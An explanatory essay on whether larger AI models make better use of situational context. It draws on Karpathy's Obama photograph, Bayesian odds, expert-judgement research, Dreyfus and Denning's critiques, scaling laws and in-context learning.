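# Whether scaling improves models' use of situational context, and how robust learned representations are

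## Objects, situations and scale

Situational context means the facts around an object, statement or symptom that change what it is likely to be, what it means or what someone should do about it. A knife on a chopping board and a knife in a school bag are the same object in different situations. Machine learning models, programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, have become very good at naming objects, but researchers disagree about how well they use the situation. Much of the disagreement concerns scale, meaning the number of parameters in a model (the internal numbers that training adjusts), the amount of training data and the computing power used in training. Larger models do better on most tests, but that doesn't establish whether they use context as an experienced nurse or firefighter does, or whether what they learn holds up when conditions change.

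One photograph has served as an informal test of this for more than a decade. Andrej Karpathy (2012), in *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, asked what a computer would need in order to understand a picture of Barack Obama with his foot on a scale while another man weighs himself. Karpathy was then a doctoral student and later ran AI at Tesla. The objects in the picture are ordinary. Karpathy listed what a viewer adds to them in about half a second:

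- There are mirrors in the room, so some of the people are reflections.
- A man is standing on a scale. The scale fills very few pixels, and his pose gives it away.
- Obama's foot is pressing on the scale, which will therefore show too high a weight.
- The man cannot see this, because of where he is looking, and is unlikely to feel it.
- People are self-conscious about their weight, so the number will confuse him in a few seconds.
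- The people behind him foresee his confusion and find it funny.
- A president is an unlikely person to play this trick, which makes it funnier.

The standard tests of 2012 required a program to give one label per image, or labels with boxes around the objects, and almost nothing on this list would have raised its score on either. Karpathy doubted that much more data and some better training methods would be enough, as some argued. He thought the data would have to come in a form that supported such inferences, and that computers might even need bodies and years of experience in the world.

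Karpathy mistakenly placed the scene in a hallway. The original caption, reprinted in *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"* (Eversberg, 2024), places it in a volleyball locker room at the University of Texas on August 9, 2010. A viewer can hardly get the sport or the date from the image alone. When a model gives a wrong answer, there are three possible causes. The model may have failed to recognise an object, such as a pale scale on a pale floor. It may have recognised everything but made poor use of the surroundings. Or its input may have lacked the decisive fact, as the image probably does for the sport and the date, in which case no improvement to the model would have helped.

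In May 2022, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested the photograph on Flamingo, a vision-language model trained on images and text to answer questions about images. Karpathy called the demonstration "not exactly convincing, but cute", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind gives a taste of Google's possible answer to ChatGPT*. Some answers were wrong or imprecise, and the questions steered the model heavily. Karpathy could not tell whether Flamingo had understood the joke, but he thought it was getting close.

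Steering the model with questions is a problem for the test, because any question that mentions Obama's foot gives away much of the joke. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the model, reports that it sometimes gave answers that fitted the wording of a question but were wrong for the picture. It also guessed when the picture did not contain enough information to answer.

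Models have become far stronger since then, but the photograph has become a worse test because they may have encountered it in training. It is on Flickr, and Karpathy's post explains the joke line by line. Azerbayev (2023) presented it as a standing challenge for the field in *Flamingo*, a Yale lecture on the model of that name. Flamingo's training data included text and images from about 43 million web pages. OpenAI also trained GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, on material from the internet (*GPTV System Card*). *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (2023) reproduces the passage in which OpenAI declined to describe how it built GPT-4's dataset, so outsiders cannot check whether the photograph was included. A model that explains the joke today may have worked it out or may be repeating Karpathy's explanation. An unpublished photograph of a similar prank would make a fairer test. So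 would an edited copy in which the foot rests on the floor, because a model that still describes the prank is relying on memory. Whether a model names Obama is also a poor measure, because some chat assistants decline to identify people in photographs as a matter of policy.

*How Well Can Vison-Language Models Understand Humans' Intention* (early 2025) tested vision-language models on more than one picture and found that some could infer what people in a scene intended, but that they often needed further training to use subtle cues.

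### Context as evidence and context as meaning

Karpathy's list mixes two uses of context: identifying objects and people, and understanding what is happening. The surrounding suits make it more likely that a few pixels of face belong to Obama, and the man's pose makes it more likely that the pale patch beneath him is a scale. To get the joke, a viewer who is certain of every object in the room must still work out what a foot on the scale means.

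Research on object detection, the task of finding and labelling the things in an image, has mostly used context as evidence of what an object is. *Context in object detection* (Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 265 publications on the subject. In one of its examples, a blurred keyboard is hard to identify by itself but easy to identify on a desk in front of a monitor. Similarly, a photograph of a city street probably does not contain a lion. The review also lists objects out of context as a persistent difficulty, since the regularities that help with ordinary scenes hinder detection when something is out of place.

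Probability theory has an exact rule for combining what the surroundings suggest with what the object looks like. It is Bayes' theorem, written for odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the object is, for example, a gun, given only the place. The likelihood ratio is how much more often a gun produces this shape on camera than some other object does. Multiplying them gives the posterior odds, which are the odds given both the place and the shape.

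Suppose a camera picks up a gun-like shape with a likelihood ratio of 50 (the numbers are invented for illustration). At a shooting range, the prior odds of a gun might be 1 to 10. Multiplying by 50 gives odds of 5 to 1 in favour of a gun, a probability of about 83 percent. In a schoolyard, the prior odds might be 1 to 100,000, so the same shape gives odds of 1 to 2,000, a probability of about 0.05 percent. Reaching even odds in the schoolyard would take a much clearer view, with a likelihood ratio of 100,000. Using the same likelihood ratio for both places is a simplification, because a schoolyard may hold more toys and umbrellas that resemble guns from a distance.

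None of this settles what anyone should do. At the range the object is probably a gun and the right response is to carry on. In the schoolyard it is almost certainly something else, and a person should perhaps look anyway. A simple decision rule shows why. If p is the probability of a gun, responding makes sense when p times the cost of missing a gun is greater than (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Rearranged, the rule is to respond when

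posterior odds > cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss

At odds of 1 to 2,000, a glance at the video is worthwhile if missing a real gun would be more than 2,000 times as bad as a wasted glance, and it surely would be. Sending armed police does much more harm than a glance when the object is harmless, so the same odds may not justify it. This difference has mattered in real incidents with gun-detection cameras. A system could get the probabilities exactly right and still choose the wrong response because it lacked information about the downsides of each response in a school.

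In language, the only difficulty is often working out what the speaker wants. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) gives the example of someone who says "Water!" The speaker may be dying of thirst in a desert, or may be a hiker warning a friend about a hidden stream. The listener recognizes the word either way but still has to infer what the speaker wants, as with jokes, sarcasm and hints. When people interpret language of this kind, the brain network for reasoning about other minds is more active, which suggests that they draw on more than knowledge of words and grammar. Researchers still dispute whether large language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text, need anything equivalent.

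### How experts use context, and how it misleads them

In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein began interviewing fireground commanders about decisions they had made under pressure. Most of them had not compared options. In Klein's recognition-primed decision model, the commander recognises the situation as a familiar type. Knowing the type gives the commander cues to watch, expectations about what will happen next, a sensible goal and a usual course of action. The commander imagines carrying out that action, goes ahead if it seems to work, and otherwise adjusts it or moves to the next one that comes to mind. If events don't match the expectations, the commander reassesses the situation.

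In one of Klein's cases, a lieutenant took his crew into a house with what looked like a small kitchen fire. Water had little effect on it, the living room was too hot for a fire of that size, and the fire was strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out, and shortly afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire was in the basement, and he had not known that the house had one. He saved the crew because he noticed the mismatch and did not explain it away, although he could not say at the time what was wrong. Knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words is called tacit knowledge, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus built much of his critique of AI on it.

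Stories like this one tend to be about experts who turned out to be right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, examined when such judgements deserve trust. The environment has to contain regular cues, and the expert must have had enough practice with good feedback to learn them. Firefighting and nursing largely meet these conditions, but picking stocks and forecasting politics years ahead do not, however experienced the forecaster. Kahneman and Klein also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

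Context can also distort judgement. In a study published in 2006, the cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror, with David Charlton and Ailsa Péron, tested five experienced fingerprint examiners. Each received a pair of prints that the same examiner had declared a match about five years earlier, without knowing that it was an old case. A colleague said that these were the prints from the Madrid train bombing, which the FBI had notoriously matched to the wrong man. Four of the five changed their judgement: three said that the prints did not match and one said that there was too little information to decide. The sample is very small, but the prints and the examiners were the same both times, so the story is the most likely cause of the changes, although ordinary inconsistency could also explain them.

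The odds formula helps locate the error. An examiner's job is to supply the likelihood ratio, that is, how well the prints agree. A confession or an alibi bears on the prior odds, which a court will weigh separately. If the examiner lets the confession influence the comparison, the court counts it twice. A detective deciding whom to interview next, however, should use the confession. Whether using more context shows skill, in people or in models, therefore depends on which judgement the context is supposed to inform.

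### Scale and what a model learns

Alayrac and colleagues built Flamingo in three sizes, with about 3 billion, 9 billion and 80 billion parameters. The training data included 43 million web pages, more than 2 billion captioned images and 27 million short videos. Training the largest version used 1,536 specialised chips for 15 days. Model size, data and computing power usually grow together, so it is hard to tell which of them produced an improvement. The number of training examples is also a poor measure of their quality. When the team trained small image models for comparison, one trained on 312 million pictures with fuller captions classified 40.8 percent of test images correctly, while one trained on 1.8 billion pictures with sketchier captions classified 35.2 percent correctly.

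A scaling law is a fitted formula, usually a power law, that relates some measure of performance or behaviour to scale. In the best-known example, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's average error in predicting text is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.076, as long as data and computing power are not the bottleneck. Ten times the parameters then cuts the error by about 16 percent. Because the formula describes an average over a great deal of text, a rare situation in which one circumstance is decisive has little effect on it.

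Alayrac and colleagues noted that nobody had yet established scaling laws for vision-language models, and their own scores give some reason not to assume them. On questions about images that require outside knowledge, accuracy without worked examples rose with model size, from 41.2 to 44.7 to 50.6 percent. They also tested the models on hateful memes, where the meaning often depends on how a caption and a picture combine, and where guessing would score 50. Without worked examples, the three models scored 53.7, 57.0 and 46.4, so the largest did worst. With 32 examples in the prompt to make the task clear, they scored 56.3, 63.5 and 70.0, and the largest did best. All three models used an image component of the same size, so the comparison tests only the effect of enlarging the parts that process language and connect it to the image.

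That image component produces a learned representation, the internal numerical encoding of an input that a model acquires in training and bases its outputs on. The team trained it by matching pictures to captions. One network turned each picture into a list of 1,376 numbers, and another did the same for each caption. For every caption i in a large batch, training pushed up the quantity

exp(β Lᵢ·Vᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(β Lᵢ·Vⱼ)

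where Lᵢ is the encoding of the caption, Vᵢ that of its own picture, and Vⱼ runs over all the pictures in the batch. The dot product measures how similar two encodings are, and β is a factor that training adjusts. The quantity is large when a caption lies closer to its own picture than to the others. A matching term works from pictures to captions.

In the finished Flamingo, another component condenses each image, already shrunk to 320 by 320 pixels, into 64 units for the language part to use. If these steps lose the contact between Obama's shoe and the scale, later reasoning cannot restore it. The matching formula also does not separate an object from its surroundings, so anything that helps pick out the right caption can enter the representation.

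A training set might contain 1,000 photographs of cows, 950 of them on grass, and 1,000 of camels, 950 of them on sand. The link between grass and the label "cow" is a spurious correlation, one that holds in the training data but is not what makes the label correct. A model that adopts the rule "grass means cow" has learned a shortcut. It is right 95 percent of the time but wrong about every cow on sand. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, is zero.

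Grass is still legitimate evidence of a cow under the odds formula, and a model that ignored it would do worse on blurred photographs. The shortcut fails because it lets the background outweigh a clearly visible animal. It fails more often under distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use, such as when a farmer in dry country photographs a herd. Robustness is how well performance holds when the input changes in ways that should not change the answer, such as sand replacing grass behind the same cow. Adding parameters does not change the proportion of cows on grass in the training set, and adding data changes it only if the new data includes cows on sand.

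## The case that scale cannot supply context

Some critics of AI hold that no amount of data or computing power will give a machine a human sense of the situation. Hubert Dreyfus, who taught at MIT in the 1960s and later at Berkeley, first made this argument against programs that worked from hand-written facts and rules. He said that human experts mostly act without consulting rules, and that some of what they do may fit no rule at all. He added that even an expert who can state a rule cannot say how she tells that it applies to a particular case.

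The University of Houston's *Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98* (1998) uses a horse-racing example to show why the last point matters. People predicting a race look at the jockey's record and ignore the plants beside the track. But if the jockey is allergic to goldenrod and the track is full of it, the plants matter. A programmer could add a rule about goldenrod, but the program would then need another rule for when to apply that one, and so on.

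### The frame problem

AI researchers ran into a narrow form of this difficulty in 1969, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to describe actions in formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules:

- After someone paints an object a colour, it has that colour.
- After someone moves an object to a place, it is in that place.

Suppose someone paints a red object blue in the house and then moves it to the garden. Given only the rules that painting changes an object's colour and moving changes its position, it follows logically that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object also changes its colour. The programmer has to add that moving leaves colour unchanged and that painting leaves position unchanged. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost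 M × N extra statements, so 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need nearly 100,000.

The programmer wants the program to assume by default that nothing changes unless there is evidence that it did. Classical logic cannot express this default, because adding a fact never cancels an earlier conclusion, and the default has exceptions that nobody can list in advance (someone might move the object into a pot of paint). Researchers developed logics in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion, and these have more or less solved the technical problem.

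Philosophers took over the name "frame problem" for a wider problem, which remains in dispute. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines it as the difficulty of explaining how any non-magical system manages to be sensitive to what is relevant in a given context. For example, when a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, it can now fill the cup, part of the shelf is bare, and any spoon in the cup has moved too. Being able to fill the cup matters if the robot's job is to make tea, and the bare shelf matters if its job is to clean the cupboard. Fast search doesn't remove the difficulty. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but someone has to realise first that they are relevant to the question.

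Dreyfus (2007) recalls in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* that Marvin Minsky, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, thought a few million facts would be enough for common sense. Minsky proposed organising them into "frames", each of which describes a typical situation, such as a child's birthday party, and lists the facts that normally matter there. Dreyfus objected that a program would have to recognise that it was at a birthday party before it could use that frame. It would need another frame to do this, another to select that one, and so on.

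One answer is that people also miss relevant facts, as beginners at chess do, so a machine needs only a rough rule for when to stop looking. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that this leaves the original question open, because someone still has to decide what the rough rule is. Dreyfus's own answer was that people have learned to see situations as calling for certain responses, so they never start on the regress. In a similar way, a city looks different to someone who knows the way around it.

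Dreyfus also attacked the idea that success on simple problems shows that a method will work on hard ones. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. A review of Dreyfus's work in The New York Review of Books identified the same target, the principle that "more of the same" will eventually solve the problem. This part of his case bears most directly on scale. It has less force against a measured trend, such as a scaling law, than against a guess from a toy problem. But a scaling law describes an average, which a case like the jockey with an allergy barely affects.

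### What changes when the machine learns

Most of this argument concerns knowledge that people write down for a machine, and neural networks do not learn that way. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus accepted that networks do not rely on the assumption that every domain must have a theory made of facts and rules, which Hubert had spent two decades attacking. They suggested that common sense may be know-how. A child who plays with liquids and solids every day for several years may just learn typical cases and typical responses. This resembles training a network on examples.

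They still doubted that networks would get far. A network that has learned from examples should treat new cases of the same type in the same way, but the examples do not determine what the type is. If a network trained on the photographs of cows on grass labels an empty meadow "cow", its designer will call this a mistake, but one could equally say that it learned a different category that also fits the training pictures. A designer can rule out unwanted categories in advance, but then the network has only the common sense that the designer built in for that setting. The brothers concluded that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared human needs, desires and emotions and had a humanlike body that could be hurt.

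The ambiguity they describe is real, and shortcuts are an example of it, but their remedy is harder to accept. Photographs of cows on beaches and of empty meadows would also separate the two categories, without requiring a body. Perhaps no collection of examples covers enough of ordinary life for this to work everywhere, but that is a claim about data that experiments can test.

In *Why we do not have to worry about speaking the language of the computer*, Dreyfus wrote that conversing with computers in ordinary language was "not in principle impossible", though he doubted that the techniques of the time would ever come close. Computers now do so, using different techniques from the ones he criticised.

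### Denning and Arquilla's context problem

Computer scientist Peter Denning and defence analyst John Arquilla applied Dreyfus's argument to modern networks in *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 column in *Communications of the ACM*. They describe people as context-sensitive and machines as context-free, and attribute the difference to how computers are designed. A computer is fast because everything it needs is encoded in local data that it can fetch quickly, but this design also cuts it off from the human situation around it. That situation includes what they call a "background of obviousness", things so familiar that nobody has ever stated them.

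They accept that a neural network generates its own rules. But those rules stay fixed after training, so the network cannot adapt to a new situation unless it is retrained on new data, which takes too long for real-time use. They conclude that neural networks are unlikely to perform as well as human experts. They also conclude that engineers must test a network thoroughly in each new setting, and that designers should pair machines with people and leave judgement to the people.

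The column treats several kinds of failure as one. In one example, a sign reader mistakes a bird-stained stop sign for a speed limit sign, which is a failure to recognise an object. In another, a 2021 drone strike in Kabul killed a family, and the decisive facts may never have reached the algorithm. The column also uses "context" to mean both the conditions in which people use a machine and the shared human background that gives actions their meaning. A network that understands human culture may still fail under new lighting, so that kind of failure is weak evidence that a network lacks such understanding.

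The claim about expert level was too broad even in 2022. Denning and Arquilla mention AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's Go champion with a move that human players thought absurd, and they credit this to superior searching. But Go has far too many lines of play for a program to search them all. AlphaGo used neural networks trained on games to choose which moves to examine, so it had learned which moves were relevant without anyone writing that down. Dreyfus would have answered that Go is a closed world, in which the rules fix in advance what could matter. That objection is fair, and it narrows the claim about expert level to open-ended situations.

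The point about fixed rules has held up worst. A language model's parameters do stay the same after training, but its behaviour also depends on the text it receives. Most language models are transformers, in which each layer recalculates a word's encoding by mixing in the encodings of other words, in proportions that depend on what those words are. "Bank" therefore has a different encoding after "river" than after "savings", so the model is not literally context-free. It can also change how it handles a task without retraining. Examples in the prompt raised the largest Flamingo model's score on hateful memes, a result its developers published months before the column appeared.

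Adapting to text in the input answers only part of the objection. Someone still has to know which circumstances matter and put them in the prompt, or the model has to detect that information is missing and request it. In the goldenrod case, a user who mentions the allergy and the plants has already done most of the work by identifying the relevant facts.

### The argument of *Turing's Mistake*

Denning (2026), in *Turing's Mistake*, a short book published in July, goes further than the column and says outright that scale will not help. The mistake of the title is Alan Turing's assumption in 1950 that intelligence can exist without a body and can therefore arise in software. According to the publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, the core of the argument runs as follows:

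1. A computer can work only with data and instructions that are encoded in a physical form it can process.
2. Tacit knowledge resists such encoding. Denning names five areas of it: common sense, everyday dealings with people and surroundings, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and social and historical culture.
3. The context that gives words their meaning rests on earlier conversations in earlier contexts, which rest on others, without end.
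4. Larger neural networks will therefore not enable language models to acquire the embodied knowledge that people call culture, or to think in a way that is indistinguishable from human thought.

Denning's main historical evidence is Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to build a database of common sense by hand. After 40 years it held 25 million entries but still had not turned expert systems into experts. Denning thinks this confirms that much of what experts know cannot be put into propositions. According to the University of Houston's notes, Lenat also tried to write rules for relevance, but the attempt failed after more than 1,000 of them, which is the regress that Dreyfus predicted.

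Cyc is good evidence against writing common sense down one statement at a time, but it provides little evidence about systems that acquire knowledge in another way. It also doesn't show which part of the project failed. Cyc supports premise 2 only if the missing knowledge was impossible to state. The database may instead have been too small, or it may have contained the right facts with no good way to find them.

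**Encoding.** The first premise is true of digital computers, but it is a weak claim. A microphone and a computer can encode a violin recital without anyone describing how to play. The argument depends on the stronger claim that knowledge must itself be encoded, as statements or instructions, before a machine can have it, and machine learning was developed to avoid that step. Components' *Building Heideggerian AI* illustrates the difference with strawberries. A programmer can list their features (red, dimpled, roughly conical) or show a model many strawberries until it recognises them.

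Tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot state, can still leave a pattern in what they say or do. Most English speakers say "a big red ball" and never "a red big ball", though few could give the rule. A large enough collection of English sentences contains evidence of the rule, and a model that predicts those sentences well has to learn it in some form. Dreyfus and Dreyfus themselves described an early case, in which Geoffrey Hinton trained a small network on family relationships without giving it features such as generation or nationality. The network learned the relationships, and some of its internal units came to correspond roughly to such features, though most had no interpretation.

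Denning grants that neural networks will form a "machine tacit knowledge" that people cannot understand. This is a large concession, because it means a machine can hold knowledge that nobody has put into words. Denning still claims that human tacit knowledge is out of machines' reach because it is embodied. But Denning also says that how people hold this knowledge is "largely a mystery" and that nobody knows what to measure in the body to reveal it. If so, it is hard to see how anyone could know that recordings of human behaviour contain none of it.

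Denning argues that a robot with no biological body cannot grasp how a violinist feels when playing or how an audience feels when listening. That may be right, but the example mixes the question of whether a machine feels anything with the separate question of whether it judges a situation well. When a model reads a patient's record, only the second question matters to the patient.

**Endless context.** An endless chain of background can have a limited effect. Suppose, for illustration, that each earlier layer of conversation matters half as much as the one after it. The ten most recent layers then carry 99.9 percent of the total influence, and a listener who ignores the rest will rarely go wrong. Real background is less orderly, and a remote fact is sometimes decisive, as in the goldenrod example. But people handle context with finite memories, so a finite system can do it without following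 the regress to its end. Dreyfus attributed this ability to trained skill. A network that has learned from examples also responds without looking up a rule about which rule applies, though the regress argument doesn't establish whether it responds to the right things.

A related argument, by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, has the same weak point. Simon (2024) restates the argument in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* before arguing against it. In this restatement, the premises are that some complex systems cannot be modelled accurately enough on a computer, that people cope with the world, and that if brains were computers, people could cope only by modelling some of those systems accurately enough. The conclusion is that brains are not computers. The argument depends most on the third premise, but everyday life gives reason to doubt it. For example, a person can decide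 to take an umbrella without a good model of the atmosphere.

If the premises were sound, they would rule out small models as firmly as large ones, so the argument contains no specific account of what happens as models grow. It does imply that performance on anything requiring tacit knowledge should stop improving at some point below the human level, whatever the size of the model. Denning goes further than Dreyfus, who doubted only particular techniques. The publisher's description of *Turing's Mistake* states that machines can never know tacit knowledge.

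### Reactions in 2026

Two articles discussed the book in July 2026. In *Will Human-Level Artificial Intelligence Remain Out of Reach?*, written in Hebrew for the Israeli science site Hayadan, Avi Blizovsky (2026) cautioned that the book argues a thesis and does not show experimentally that human-level AI is impossible. Sandle (2026) was more sympathetic in *Has AI been chasing the wrong dream since Alan Turing?*, a review for Digital Journal. Sandle reads the book as replacing Turing's question about imitation with the question of which parts of human intelligence people should not mistake for computation.

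In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) discusses an earlier Nature commentary that took the opposite position. It declared that language models already have general intelligence if they are judged by the standard applied to people and not expected to be perfect. Salvaggio is sceptical and traces the claim to functionalism, a theory of mind on which consistently intelligent behaviour is what counts. Tests can settle whether a machine uses context well, but a functionalist and Denning could agree on every result and still disagree about whether the machine understands.

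### What remains of the case

Two parts of the argument still hold after these replies. The first concerns knowledge that leaves no trace in the data. A ward may have an unwritten understanding that one patient's family must hear bad news from a particular nurse. If nothing in the records states or reflects this, a model trained on them cannot learn it, however large the model is. This is a narrower claim than saying a computer cannot represent such knowledge, because the limit comes from what people have recorded. Klein's lieutenant could not explain why the fire felt wrong, yet a thermometer and a microphone could have registered the heat and the quiet. More sensors would capture some of the missing knowledge but not all of it, since much of what people know about each other comes from years of dealings that nobody records.

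The second is Denning and Arquilla's point that a network does not notice when someone uses it outside the conditions it was trained for. For an ordinary image classifier this follows from the arithmetic. A model trained on cows and camels gives each label a score and converts the scores to probabilities:

P(cow) = exp(s_cow) ÷ (exp(s_cow) + exp(s_camel))

The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the model has no way to answer "neither". If a tractor in a green field scores 4 for cow and 1 for camel, the output is 95 percent cow. Engineers can add a second program that flags unfamiliar inputs, so "cannot" is too strong for machines in general. But such a program only reacts to images that look unusual. Suppose a clinic starts sending a scan-reading model only scans from patients a doctor has already judged low-risk. Each scan looks as normal as before, so the pixels don't show that the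 prior odds of disease have fallen.

The most direct evidence against the wider view would be a model that matches experts on new cases in which one circumstance reverses the usual answer. The experts would have to be unable to state the rule they use, and the input would have to include the circumstance without pointing it out. Steady improvement towards the expert level as models grow, with the training data held fixed, would count against the claim about scale in particular. So would a model that, without prompting, detects a change in its setting and identifies what further information it needs. The wider view would gain support if larger models kept getting better at naming what is present but made just as many errors about its significance, even when the input included every relevant fact.

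Defenders of the view would have to accept such tests in advance. If they attribute every success to imitation and every failure to missing tacit knowledge, no result could count against the view.

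## The case that learning supplies context, through size or through data

Denning reads the failure of Cyc as evidence that common sense cannot be put into a computer. Other researchers concluded from such failures that people should stop writing knowledge down for machines and let the machines learn it. The best-known statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision: researchers built in their own understanding of the subject, which helped for a while, and then a general method that used far more computing power overtook their systems. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, for example, statistical methods beat programs that contained special knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

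Sutton agrees with Dreyfus that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, but concludes that programmers should build methods that can discover this complexity, mainly search and learning. People who accept this disagree about what makes learning succeed. Some credit scale, above all the number of parameters, while others credit the make-up of the training data. The second group holds that a model learns which cues are reliable only if its examples include cases where the misleading correlations don't hold.

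### Why prediction rewards context

The argument for scale starts from what a language model does in training, which is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Take two sentences with a gap:

- The patient had eaten breakfast, so the surgeon ___ the operation.
- The patient had eaten nothing since midnight, so the surgeon ___ the operation.

The likely words are "postponed" and "began", because a patient with a full stomach may inhale vomit under anaesthesia, a risk neither sentence mentions. The words next to the gap are identical, so a model can tell the two cases apart only by using what the patient ate.

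In training, a model's loss on each word is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten such sentences mentions breakfast and that only these two verbs occur. A model that ignores the meal can do no better than give "began" 90 percent and "postponed" 10 percent every time, for an average loss of 0.33. A model that uses the meal and gives the right verb 99 percent has a loss of 0.01. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, so it favours using the meal even though nobody wrote a rule about anaesthesia.

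Training a model to match pictures to captions works similarly. Suppose a batch contains two photographs of a man on a scale, and in only one of them a colleague is pressing on it with his foot. A model that does not detect the foot cannot determine which caption belongs to which photograph, so its average loss on the pair is at least ln 2, about 0.69. If the batch contains only one photograph with a scale, the model can match it by detecting the scale, and encoding the foot would barely reduce the loss.

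Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, took the argument much further in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that a model can predict text well only if it understands the reality that produced the text. He reasoned that people's thoughts and feelings produce what they write, so a good enough predictor would have to infer those too.

The phrase "good enough" is the weak point, because rare cases barely affect the average loss. If sentences about breakfast and surgery account for one word in a million, taking the meal into account lowers the average loss by about 0.0000003. A model can still learn the connection, because training adjusts the model in response to each sentence.

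### What the scaling laws measure

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) based its power law on models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. It also measured the loss at each position in passages of 1,024 tokens, which bears more directly on context. Larger models did better at every position except the first, where there is no earlier text. In a model of fixed size, the loss fell steadily as the amount of preceding text grew. Models learned short-range patterns first and longer-range ones later.

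In the same experiments, scale did not seem to make models more robust to unfamiliar text. Larger models had lower loss on books, Wikipedia and other text unlike the training data, but that loss remained higher than on familiar text by a roughly constant amount at every model size.

*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) extended the work to images and video. Model size affected the loss in much the same way in each medium, but the effect of context varied. In language and video, the loss fell with more preceding context, whereas in images it was highest for the first pixels and those near the centre.

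A common later version of the scaling law, which *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) applies to models that learn from text and images together, adds a floor:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Enlarging the model shrinks the second term and adding data shrinks the third, but neither changes E. If N is too small for the data, the model cannot represent everything it could learn from them. If D is too small, extra parameters help little. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats such formulas as local fits to experiments, since the slope can differ between ranges.

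One recent theory connects the amount of training data directly to the use of context. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from the fact that the statistical link between two words weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^−β (a different β from the one above). A training set of P tokens gives only a noisy estimate of that link, with noise of about P^−1/2. A model can learn to use a word n places back only if the link stands out from the noise. Setting the two equal gives the greatest usable distance:

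n* ∝ P^(1 ÷ 2β)

On a collection of short stories, the team measured β as 0.88, so ten times as much training text should let a model use context from about 3.7 times as far back. They also measured how quickly uncertainty about the next word falls as more text precedes it, which gave a second exponent, γ, of 0.325. Together, the two exponents predict that the loss above the floor falls with the amount of data to the power −γ ÷ 2β, or −0.185. Small transformers trained on the stories matched this prediction, and results on Wikipedia articles also fitted the theory.

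This is good evidence that more data improves models' use of context, at least by letting them reach further back. However, the usable distances in these experiments were only a few tens of tokens, and the team leaves open whether the theory holds for models that read 100,000 tokens or more. It is also easier for a model to reach a distant word than to identify it as the relevant one.

For vision-language models, parameter count is a poor guide to performance. In *What Transfers from Text to Vision?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built more than 150 of these models on 34 language models from seven families, using the same training recipe. Language models of equal size differ in how much text they learned from, and developers often don't disclose the amount, so Li and colleagues replaced parameter count with a score from more than 200 text tests. On two families, this cut the average error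 in predicting training loss from 0.0383 to 0.0087. A formula fitted to smaller models predicted the average accuracy of two 72-billion-parameter models to within two percentage points.

These results support a looser version of the case for scale, in which parameters and data together build text abilities that carry over to images. But higher scores on some text tests went with worse performance on images. The image score also averages 35 tests of very different skills, from reading charts to solving science puzzles, so a model could improve on most of them without getting better at judging situations.

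### Learning from examples in the input

In-context learning means picking up a task from the input without retraining, as Flamingo did with hateful memes. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) divides it into zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot learning, according to whether the input contains no worked examples, one or a few. Training a model to predict text can produce this ability because ordinary text contains many glossaries, tables and lists of questions and answers. A model can better predict the fourth line of a French–English glossary if it has identified the text as a glossary from the first three.

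*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, brought wide attention to models' ability to learn from a few examples in the prompt. GPT-3 was about ten times as large as earlier models of its kind, and scores rose faster with model size when the prompt included a few examples than when it included none. This mattered to an older debate because researchers had cited the poor few-shot learning of earlier systems as evidence that human learning relies on quickly building models from prior knowledge and not on pattern recognition alone (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024).

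In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in models that learn from text and images together from the start. They trained models of six sizes, with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters (those the model uses for any one token), each on 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion tokens of multimodal data. Across 21 tests, giving the smallest model three worked examples added almost nothing to its score, while doing so added 1.80 points at 874 million parameters and 2.43 points at 3 billion. The benefit never appeared during training in models of up to 340 million parameters, but in the two largest it appeared early and generally grew. The benefit therefore required both enough parameters and enough data.

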